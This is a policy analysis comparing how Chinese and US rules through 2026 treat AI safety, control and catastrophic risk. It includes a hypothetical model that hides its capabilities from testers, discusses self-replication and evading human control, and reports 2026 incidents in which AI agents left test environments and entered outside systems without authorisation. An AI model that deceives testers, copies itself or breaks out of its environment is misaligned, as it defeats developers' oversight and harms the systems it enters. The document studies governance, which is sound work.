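Xi has called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI since at least 2018. The word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), is as flexible as *anquan*. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, also writing for DigiChina, says it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean human control of machines. Context usually makes clear which meaning the writer intends.

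Political control means that the authorities can decide what information a technology spreads. The Party's complaint against the news app Toutiao concerned this kind of control. The content rules in the Interim Measures are meant to secure it, although the Measures never use the word *kekong*.

The cybersecurity meaning is closer to ordinary engineering. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of principles from a government expert committee renders one heading as "Secure/safe and controllable", keeping both English words for *anquan*. Under that heading, the committee asks for AI systems that people can explain, audit and trace, and that are robust and hard to tamper with. A developer could work on all of these properties without worrying that a system might resist its makers.

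The preference for domestic technology comes from an older debate about telecommunications. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) reports that leaders of China's industry ministry stressed that foreign networks tended not to be "controllable", so China had to build networks that were "independent and controllable". TC260 applied similar thinking to AI when it told chatbot companies to check whether their supply of chips and software was stable. Safety in this sense is unrelated to how a model behaves, since a model trained in China on Chinese chips could be "independent and controllable" and still ignore its developers' instructions.

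Human control appears most clearly in the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). Under "controllability," the norms give people the right to stop an AI system at any time and require that AI always remain under human control. They apply to research as well as finished products, but include no penalties or means of enforcement.

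The same meaning appears in the 2025 update of China's non-binding AI safety framework, which added ultimate human control and value alignment to its principles, according to China Daily. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the update was meant to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" and to guard against runaway risks to human survival. Hong had also helped draft TC260's chatbot requirements, so at least one Chinese expert has worked on both content security and loss of control.

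Hong's comment does not prove that Xi meant the same thing in 2018, and the other meanings remained in use after the newer one appeared. Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation* reports that in a 2026 speech, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called for "safe and controllable" AI and for an industry able to withstand foreign pressure. A demand for "controllable" AI is therefore weak evidence of concern about loss of control unless the text also mentions people stopping or correcting a machine.

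### "Safe, secure, and trustworthy"

The American phrase was broad too. EO 14110 has "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title but never defines the phrase. The closest it comes is a passage saying that testing should ensure AI systems "function as intended", resist misuse and dangerous modification, and comply with federal law. Requiring a system to "function as intended" would rule out misalignment, but also ordinary software bugs.

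The order's definition of red-teaming combines these concerns. Testers might look for discriminatory output such as racial bias, "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", or ways a person could misuse the system, such as getting help with cyberattacks.

The order's strongest AI safety requirements concerned national security. It required developers to submit reports and agencies to assess how AI might expose critical infrastructure to failures and attacks. Agencies also had to review their own data for anything that could help someone train an AI system to develop biological or nuclear weapons.

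Under "trustworthy," the order included civil rights and consumer protection. Biden wrote that his administration would not tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage people already denied equal opportunity, and that Americans could trust AI only if those who built and used it were accountable. But the order mostly pursued these aims through guidance and existing laws. It imposed new reporting duties on AI developers only for the largest models and computing clusters, so its new requirements for companies reflected a much narrower idea of safety than its broader aims did.

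### Where the two ideas overlapped

Both governments wanted people to know when AI had made an image or video. China required labels, while the United States relied on company promises and, for the government's own content, on guidance to agencies. President Biden's executive order also sought ways to stop AI from producing sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. China's ban on obscene content would cover much of the same material.

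Both texts addressed discrimination. The Chinese list of protected traits included region and occupation. EO 14110 focused on decisions about jobs, housing, credit and criminal justice. It also encouraged a federal accessibility board to advise on AI that analyses people's gaze, gait or hand movements. Such AI might treat people with disabilities unfairly.

China's Interim Measures limited the personal data that providers could collect and keep. The American order also addressed the government's own practices, including buying personal data and using AI in policing and in deciding who receives public benefits. The Interim Measures set no comparable limits on how Chinese officials use AI.

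The two governments differed most on misinformation. China banned "fake and harmful information" and left officials to decide what qualified. EO 14110 listed disinformation among the harms of AI but did not forbid false statements. Its measures were meant to help people recognise synthetic content.

### A small public chatbot gives a forbidden political answer

The following four hypothetical cases assume that both the Interim Measures and EO 14110 are in force, as they were in 2024. In the first, a start-up in China offers a free chatbot that was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the chatbot tells a user that Taiwan should declare independence.

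The Interim Measures clearly cover a public AI service that gives an answer inciting separatism or undermining national unity. Article 2 applies because the service is open to the public, whatever the size of the model. Article 4 bans such content, and Article 9 makes the company responsible for it. Article 14 requires the company, once it discovers the content, to stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. TC260's pass mark allows some bad answers in testing, but Article 4 contains no such allowance.

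The text is less clear on whether the start-up had to file. Article 17 requires filing only for services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and sets no test for this. A chatbot that discusses politics probably qualifies, but one that suggests recipes might not. Regulators have expected public generative AI services to file or register anyway.

EO 14110 would not have covered the same chatbot in the United States. Its model is below the compute threshold, and political opinions are not among the kinds of danger in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A federal rule dictating a chatbot's political answers would also probably have violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

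### A very large in-house model deceives its testers

Suppose a company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and lets only its own engineers use it. During safety tests, the model hides what it can do.

In the United States, the amount of computation alone would have required the company to report the training under Section 4.2. Section 3(k) also mentions deception, and its examples of danger include models "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight." "Permitting" could mean that the model evades control by itself or that it helps a person do so, but a model that deceives its own testers fits either reading.

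Companies had a weaker duty to report the deception itself, because deception was not one of the four subjects on which they initially had to report test results. A company could have argued that it had to mention the deception only if it affected one of those results.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule that never took effect, would have narrowed this gap by letting officials ask for any other information about a model's safety and reliability. Even a full reporting duty would not have revealed a successful deception, because the company would have honestly reported that its model had passed.

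In China, Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts the company because it offers no service to the public. The 2021 ethical norms cover research and would require the company to keep the model under human control, but they carry no penalty for violations. Since March 2026, the trial measures on ethics review may require an internal committee to examine such a project. If the company later turned the model into a public chatbot, regulators would test it before launch, though TC260's scored tests do not measure deception.

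### A downloadable model helps with biological weapons

In this case, a developer posts online the weights of a model that can substantially help a person without scientific training make a biological weapon. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards.

The model fits the American definition of a dual-use foundation model if it is also large and general enough. The order lists this kind of help with weapons as its first example of a serious risk. But the developer initially had to report the model only if it exceeded a compute threshold, which was lower for biological models, so a smaller model with the same ability could go unreported.

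The order did not stop developers from posting a model's weights. Section 4.6 only asked for a public consultation and a report. In response, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, recommended monitoring open models but not restricting those then available (*FACT SHEET*, 2024). It left open the possibility of restrictions if later evidence justified them. The order's rules on synthetic DNA might have caught a weapon-maker later, when buying materials, but they covered only purchases by recipients of federal research funding.

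The Chinese text leaves it unclear whether posting a model's weights counts as providing a service. The Future of Privacy Forum asked about downloadable models when the CAC published its April 2023 draft, and the final text does not answer the question. Article 22 includes services offered through programmable interfaces "and other means", which could support a broad reading. On a narrow reading, the developer has released a tool, and only a company that uses it to run a public service is a provider.

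Even on the broad reading, the rules are poorly suited to this danger. Instructions for a biological weapon would probably break the ban on terrorist or otherwise illegal content, but TC260's list of 31 risks does not mention such weapons. Article 14 requires a provider to stop generation and correct the model, but the provider cannot do this for copies already on other people's computers.

Chinese officials may not need a clear legal provision to stop a company from releasing model weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (2026) argues that they could do so by legal or other means. It infers that they did not see recent open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as an unacceptable risk. That inference is reasonable, but it does not show that anyone had tested whether those models could help with biological weapons.

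Openness also has security benefits for Beijing. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that users such as the military can run an open model offline on classified data, without relying on a foreign supplier that might cut them off. A downloadable model can thus improve *anquan* by making China less dependent on foreign technology, but it can also weaken *anquan* because dangerous abilities cannot be withdrawn once released.

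### A business tool has no public users

Suppose a company uses generative AI to assess job applications. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts the company if its own staff built the tool and only they use it. If a software company sells the tool to other employers, it is unclear whether the Measures apply. Covington's *A Practitioner's Guide to China's New Generative AI Reg* (2023) predicts that regulators will decide case by case what counts as a service "to the public".

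It is unclear whether the Measures cover a hiring tool that an employer uses privately. Article 22 defines users as organisations as well as individuals, which suggests that selling to businesses could count as serving the public. But Article 2 exempts companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, which seems to include the employer. If the Measures did cover the tool, its provider would have to comply with Article 4's ban on discrimination, but might not need to file under Article 17 because the tool would have little power to influence public opinion.

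In the United States, it made no difference that the tool had no public users. Under EO 14110, the developer of the underlying model had to report it if it exceeded the compute threshold. Otherwise, the order affected the tool mainly through guidance, including advice for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when hiring with AI. The order gave individuals no new right to sue, so an applicant who suspected bias would have had to rely on existing employment law.

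## Did catastrophic risk count as a concern of the US government?

In 2023 the US government treated catastrophic misuse of AI as a federal concern. EO 14110 required companies to report on it and assigned related work to several agencies. The order mentioned loss of control in two short clauses, and a list of voluntary tests included it a year later. After Trump revoked the order, federal concern about AI-enabled hacking returned in 2026, and officials went further than Biden had by keeping models off the open market. Concern about misalignment returned mainly in a voluntary agreement with six companies.

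### What officials said in 2023

Vice President Harris gave a detailed account of the administration's view in a speech at the US Embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. She warned of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and of biological weapons, designed with AI, that could endanger millions of people. She said such threats are often called existential because they could endanger humanity's existence.

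Harris then applied the word "existential" to harms that AI was already causing, such as an elderly man losing his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, or a woman being threatened by an abusive partner with faked explicit photographs. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the people who suffered them. Harris was arguing for attention to both these harms and catastrophic ones. But an official who used "existential" in her sense might have meant harm to one person, so the word is poor evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

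Both of Harris's large-scale examples were also cases of misuse, in which a person uses AI to attack a network or build a weapon. Biden came a little closer to describing loss of control at the United Nations that September, when he said people must govern the technology and not let it govern them. But this was one line in a long speech, and it did not commit his government to any action.

### The clauses on deception and self-replication

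EO 14110 is stronger evidence than the speeches because it created duties. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model gave these examples of serious danger: help with biological or nuclear weapons, powerful hacking, and the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

The definition in Biden's order did not impose any duty by itself. In practice, the compute thresholds determined which models the order covered, so removing the clause on deception would not have changed which companies had to report in 2024.

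The clause is also narrow, and would not obviously cover a model that openly ignored an instruction to stop. A model that escaped by exploiting a software flaw might fit the example about hacking instead. But the order introduced its three examples with "such as", so officials could have added others. The order also listed a model deceiving its overseers alongside nuclear weapons as a threat to national security. That concern came largely from research on misalignment.

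The clause on self-replication had more practical effect. Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of any tests they had run for "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". A model that can copy itself to other computers is harder to stop, because switching off one copy leaves the rest running. The wording also covers a computer worm built by a criminal using AI, so the drafters may have been thinking of misuse. Either way, a positive result would have given officials warning of a possible loss of control.

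But the clause did not require any company to look for the danger. It was also temporary, and testing guidance from NIST would replace it. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the draft that the AI Safety Institute published in July 2024, focused on misuse.

Together the two clauses contain 20 words, in an order that fills 36 pages of the Federal Register.

### Was the order about alignment?

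The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) described an apparent shift in American policy from AI safety under EO 14110 to AI security under Trump. It gave "encoding alignment with human values" as its example of safety.

Little in the text of EO 14110 supports this description. The order does not contain the words "alignment", "catastrophic" or "existential". The verb "align" occurs three times, in passages about transport priorities, privacy laws in education, and agencies' contracts for AI.

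Parts of the order covered misalignment without naming it, such as the aim that systems should "function as intended". But no provision directed developers to encode human values in their models. The Congressional Research Service may have meant values such as equality and privacy, which the order aimed to protect mostly through guidance and existing law on how employers, landlords and agencies use AI.

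The contrast between safety and security is also overstated. EO 14110 required companies to describe how they protected their model weights from theft, and it treated hacking as one of the main dangers. The later change mostly narrowed the federal government's concerns. Hacking remained a priority, but companies no longer had to report on self-replication.

### Who had to do something about each danger

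The order's instructions to agencies show its priorities better than its definitions do.

| Danger | Work that EO 14110 gave federal agencies |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Evaluate how AI could help people make them; commission a National Academies study of biological risks; write screening standards for sellers of synthetic DNA and stress-test the screening; develop tools for testing models |
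| Hacking | Assess AI risks to critical infrastructure every year; try out AI for finding and fixing flaws in government software; propose rules on foreign customers of cloud companies |
| Loss of control | No task devoted to it |

The order required the Department of Homeland Security to report to the president on which types of model might help people make these weapons, and to recommend ways of regulating the training, release or use of such models. This was at least a step toward binding rules against misuse. The order did not require similar recommendations on loss of control.

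One likely reason is that the government already had departments for weapons and cybersecurity, with staff who understood those threats and could be given deadlines. No one in government had been responsible for AI systems that resist their developers' control. Tests for loss of control were also less mature in 2023, so an agency's task would have been hard to define.

The gap narrowed a little in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assigned the federal AI Safety Institute to test new models for risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", and put the Energy Department in charge of nuclear risks. System autonomy usually refers to how well a model can act without human direction, one of the abilities it would need to escape control. The memorandum also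 recognised that harm could occur "even without malicious intent". However, the institute could test models only if developers agreed, and Biden had less than three months left in office.

By the four grades of evidence, the US government had addressed misuse in binding text and had begun to enforce that text, since Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey. Binding text also addressed loss of control, but only in the clause on self-replication.

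### Too speculative or too weak?

Critics objected to official concern about catastrophe for different reasons. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued in October 2023 that large companies were stoking fear of human extinction to win rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Some researchers who studied discrimination and surveillance thought that talk of future disasters drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming.

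Commercial motives do not explain everyone's fear of AI, though sincere fears can still be mistaken. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Later that month he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which is evidence that his concern was sincere.

A better reply is that reporting was a small burden for companies that could afford such large training runs, so requiring it was a reasonable precaution even if a disaster is very unlikely. As for the second complaint, it is hard to argue that concern about catastrophe crowded present harms out of EO 14110, which had separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, though it may have drawn press attention away from them.

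EO 14110 seemed feeble to the people who took the danger most seriously, because it let every training run go ahead. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, had called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not stop.

Its defenders could answer that Biden had no clear legal power to stop one, and that officials needed test results before they could decide what to forbid. The legal argument explains why a worried government might have done so little, but it does not show that the government did enough. The testing argument would be stronger if the order had clearly required companies to run the tests.

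### How much of the concern survived in 2025?

The AI Safety Institute continued after EO 14110 ended. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The 2024 memorandum had listed the same three subjects and system autonomy, which Lutnick's list omitted. His list only gave examples, so CAISI could still test for autonomy. But "demonstrable" is a difficult standard for loss of control to meet, because testing is meant to find the danger before it appears in the world.

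CAISI also received a task closer to China's idea of AI safety. In July 2025 the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directed it to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Alignment here means a model's political slant rather than whether people can control it. The plan also recommended that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

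Other parts of the plan kept some of the earlier concern about catastrophic risk. They called for evaluations of advanced models for risks involving cyberattacks and weapons, and for a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does) and AI control. These recommendations placed no duty on developers. The administration still addressed these risks, but it had moved from supervising companies to funding research.

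### Executive Order 14409

Federal policy changed again after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had formidable hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces Trump's June executive order to that announcement.

| Date | Federal action | Danger addressed | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements on access to models before release | Not limited to one danger | No |
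| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Hacking | No |
| June 2026 | Export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Hacking | Yes |
| August 2026 | Administration completes the review framework | Unpublished | No |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign a safety accord | Misuse and misalignment | No |

According to Newsday (2026), Trump had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the administration asked for access to models 90 days before publication in an earlier draft, but cut this to about a month in the final version. EY, a consulting firm, notes that several leading developers had already agreed in May to give CAISI early access.

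The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of EO 14409, sets out a voluntary review:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
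3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose partners for early access, so that organisations such as infrastructure operators can strengthen their defences.

EO 14110 used the size of a training run as a proxy for danger. EO 14409 fixes that fault by measuring an ability directly, but it measures only hacking ability. Under its text, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify, and neither would a model that deceived its testers. The order contains nothing on biological weapons, misalignment or loss of control.

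Even its section on crime is about human culprits. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. That instruction fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal data much better than an agent that breaks in against its developer's wishes.

A companion directive on national security comes closer to addressing loss of control. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June and told security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This instruction applies to the government's own systems. "Controllable" is also nearly as ambiguous here as *kekong* is in Chinese. It could mean that operators can stop a system, or that the government, rather than the supplier, decides how to use it.

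### From a voluntary review to export controls

EO 14409 expressly rules out using its review section to create a mandatory licence for new models, but within weeks the government was restricting models by other means. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress writes that export controls forced both Fable and Mythos to be removed from public access. These accounts are compatible because a company that cannot reliably tell which users are foreign may have to block everyone.

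OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of government-vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

Trump's officials made a company withdraw a dangerous model over the risk of misuse. Biden's government could demand reports on such models but never attempted this kind of enforcement. The binding power came from export control law, so EO 14409 is a poor guide to what the government will do.

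Some critics objected that the government had gone too far. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme was really a mandatory system of approval before release. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals sell competing models.

Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the restrictions an overreaction but blamed earlier neglect. He told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that officials had dismissed the risks and so had done no preparatory work and hired no experts. He thought this had led to an opaque, "almost vibes-based" system. His criticism is plausible, but CAISI had been testing models throughout, so the government had some experience to draw on.

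Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two June directives as a turn towards a more cautious, "custodial" stance. That interpretation is fair for hacking but harder to judge for other dangers, because the details of the review are secret. The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using it.

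On 9 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to publish the framework. He had not done so by 13 October, and Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Officials may be testing for deception or self-replication under the unpublished framework, but EO 14409 gives no reason to assume they are.

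### After the agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed a similar testing incident. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without authorisation. The models were misaligned in the plain sense that they behaved in ways their developers had not intended. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they make it harder to dismiss the 2023 concern about control as speculation.

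The clearest official response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title isn't necessarily a warning about machines far more capable than people.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including hacking, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

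Two of the promises are directly about misalignment. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), auditors will assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. Companies will also try to ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is more explicit about misalignment than anything in EO 14110, and it covers models still in training as well as finished products.

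The accord is also much weaker legally. It creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. He was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety but named no members. Politics may explain part of his interest, since the midterm elections were five weeks away and a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month had found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

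In terms of the four grades, by late 2026 a president had signed a document covering misalignment and there was non-binding guidance on it, but developers had no general duty to address it. Under the accord, an auditor who finds that a model has been breaking into outside systems reports to the company's own board. After the incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that voluntary reporting had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more government visibility into the models that companies use internally.

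## Did catastrophic risk count as a concern of the Chinese government?

In 2023 Chinese officials spoke more plainly than American ones about keeping AI under human control, but China put almost nothing about it into binding rules for companies. By late 2026 President Xi Jinping had warned publicly of loss of control and Chinese standard-setters had written detailed guidance on it, but developers still had no general duty to test for it.

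### What the Interim Measures leave out

The Interim Measures do not name biological weapons, deception by AI systems or loss of control. A few of their duties might still lead regulators to a dangerous model by accident. Regulators who inspect a service can ask how its algorithms work, and they could use that power to ask whether a model had ever evaded its developers. But nothing in the Measures directs them to ask this, and they have no such power over a model that a company keeps in-house.

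The duty to stop and correct a model is also poorly suited to this danger, because only illegal content triggers it. If an AI agent copied itself to another company's server without writing anything that Chinese law prohibits, Article 14 would not clearly require its developer to act. Laws against hacking might apply, but only after the break-in. EO 14110 did slightly better, since it required American companies to report the results of any tests they had run for self-replication.

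### Two Party meetings in the spring of 2023

The CAC was still taking comments on its draft of the Measures when the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership group, met on 28 April 2023 to discuss the economy. According to Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), Politburo members attached importance to developing "artificial general intelligence" while "remaining on high alert against risks". *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, identifies this as the first Politburo readout to promote the technology.

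The English translation, "artificial general intelligence", may suggest a more advanced technology than the Politburo had in mind. The Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either a machine that matches people at most tasks or a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT.

Xinhua's readout of the meeting did not specify the risks. The sentence that mentions them comes right after one about electric car charging stations, and the readout also warns of risks in small banks and local government debt. The meeting is much better evidence that China's leaders wanted general AI than that they feared it.

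A month later the Party's main security body discussed AI. Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) reports that Xi chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission on 30 May and called for faster work to modernise the national security system. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) adds that the meeting stressed the need to protect political security and improve the security governance of internet data and AI.

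This was a more serious setting than a meeting about economic growth. But "political security" in China chiefly means the Party's hold on power, and the pairing of AI with internet data suggests more concern about information than about machines that people can't stop.

### The stop button

Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, made the clearest Chinese statement on catastrophic risk in 2023. On 18 July, five days after the government published the Interim Measures, he told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), he asked countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can "press the stop button at critical moments".

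Zhang was describing loss of control in the ordinary sense, and this is clear without interpreting the word *kekong*. He also warned that terrorists or extremists could use AI to threaten international peace, and he wanted leading technology companies to avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. Neither Biden nor Harris had spoken publicly in such direct terms about stopping an AI system.

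The setting partly explains this, since the Security Council deals with war and terrorism and a speech there about chatbots' political answers would have been odd. Zhang also used the speech to accuse "a certain developed country" of obstructing other countries' technology, and his proposals placed no duty on any Chinese company.

Three months later Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries taking part in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), states that organisations that research and develop AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also proposes testing AI according to its level of risk and calls on countries to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals.

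The initiative counts as non-binding guidance, the second of the four grades of evidence. On paper it has a wider reach than the Interim Measures because it addresses researchers as well as companies that serve the public. But only part of one sentence is about human control. The initiative also covers many other subjects, from privacy to climate change, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

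China repeated the point at the Bletchley summit in November. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, cited the initiative and called for AI to remain under human control.

### Ethics review before development

The closest China came to a binding rule on loss of control in 2023 was from Wu's science ministry, not the CAC. In October the ministry and nine other departments issued trial rules on ethics review, which took effect on 1 December. According to Concordia AI, an institution doing AI research in an ethically sensitive field must set up a review committee of at least seven members. The committee examines a project's purpose, its ethical risks, the plan for reducing them and the researchers' experience.

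For three kinds of AI, local or ministerial authorities must also arrange an independent expert review before development starts:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health

The last category could include an AI agent that works for days without supervision, and the review would take place even if the developer never planned a public launch. The ethics rules therefore cover work that the Interim Measures exempt. They might also have exposed a danger earlier than EO 14110 would have, since the order required developers to report on training but not to get an independent opinion on whether to start it.

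However, the category would fit a self-driving car at least as well as a model that deceives its developers, and the rules require no test for deception or self-replication. Concordia AI thought the rules' importance would depend on how strictly officials enforced them. The 2023 rules are therefore binding and relate to loss of control, but they do not mention it explicitly.

### What China's scholars wanted

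Some of the government's advisers worried far more about catastrophic risk than its rules suggest. In October 2023, 24 researchers published an article warning that AI systems with harmful aims could permanently escape human control, possibly leading to human extinction. They wanted governments to make companies register advanced models and to test those models for dangerous abilities. Two of the Chinese authors, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, sat on the expert committee that had written China's ethical norms for AI in 2021.

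In October 2023, an industry alliance also announced a project called "Deep Alignment" and described aligning AI with human values as increasingly urgent. Four government bodies, including the CAC, had directed the alliance's founding in 2017.

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, and a group of scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a model draft. The draft would have built on the algorithm registry by requiring licences for riskier uses of AI. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the academy, led the group, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

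Chinese scholars have often influenced regulation, as the changes to the April draft of the Interim Measures show. Their views therefore suggest what officials were hearing and what a later rule might contain, but they are weaker evidence of what the government had decided was a concern. The government has never adopted the model law.

### One sentence on long-term risks

TC260 came closest to bringing catastrophic risk into the approval process for chatbots when it included a sentence on deception, self-replication and weapons in its February 2024 requirements. That sentence does not count as part of China's 2023 policy, because TC260's October 2023 draft did not include it.

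| Date | Document | Sentence on long-term risks |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2023 | TC260's draft requirements | Absent |
| 29 February 2024 | TC260-003, the final requirements | Present |
| 17 May 2024 | Draft national standard | Absent |
| 25 April 2025 | National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Absent from the requirements and the list of risks |

TC260 used "shall" for this duty, which normally marks a requirement, but a company could meet the duty just by paying attention. Eleven weeks after the sentence appeared, the draft national standard no longer included it.

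The drafters did not explain why they dropped long-term risks. The reason may be that, according to its overview, the draft from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China concentrates on the key issues that generative AI services "currently face", which would exclude long-term risks. The drafters kept another late addition to the February text, a requirement to check the supply of chips and software, so they were not simply undoing all such additions. They dropped that requirement before the final version.

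The committee's later work suggests that it was still interested in the subject after the deletion. Less than four months after the May draft, TC260 published a separate framework on AI safety that covered risks from the most advanced models. The committee seems to have moved the subject from the document that companies used to get a chatbot approved to one they didn't have to follow.

### Strong tools with a different purpose

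In October 2023, Concordia AI wrote that China had built powerful tools for governing AI, including the algorithm registry and security reviews, but was not using them against risks from the most advanced models. Concordia AI saw TC260's draft tests as a sign that regulators were working out how to evaluate models, and thought regulators could later apply the same methods to more dangerous abilities.

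This finding is stronger evidence of the government's priorities in China than a similar one would be in the United States, because Chinese regulators, unlike Biden, could already keep a chatbot off the market. They could have asked for a test of whether a model would help users with weapons as part of large-model filing. Their best excuse is that few good tests for deception or self-replication existed in 2023, whereas a censor can judge a political answer by reading it.

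Sceptics may interpret the official talk of human control as referring to the Party's control of information, or as diplomacy aimed at foreign governments.

The diplomatic explanation fits the evidence from 2023 quite well. Zhang, Xi and Wu all made their clearest statements to international audiences, while the two Party meetings in the spring referred only to unnamed risks or to security in general. Censorship fits less well as an explanation, because it applies to every answer, while the stop button was meant for use "at critical moments."

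The Communist Party could also have a selfish reason to worry about real loss of control. Sheehan and Singer include among its fears the risk that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Leaders who care mainly about their own power might therefore support research on keeping AI systems under control.

If the talk of catastrophic risk was meant only for foreigners, it should have had little effect on documents written for Chinese officials and engineers. This can be checked against the record after 2023.

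### The safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025

TC260 released its first framework, the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, on 9 September 2024. The introduction presents it as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and others. These aims and the committee's own English text suggest a foreign audience. In *AI Safety in China #17*, Concordia AI noted that the framework included risks from frontier models, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a declaration that mentioned AI going beyond human control.

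Version 2.0, released in September 2025, has much more practical detail. Its appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and recommends a system that leaves people with the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the framework recommends "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", which are similar to the stop button in Zhang's speech, here as guidance for engineers.

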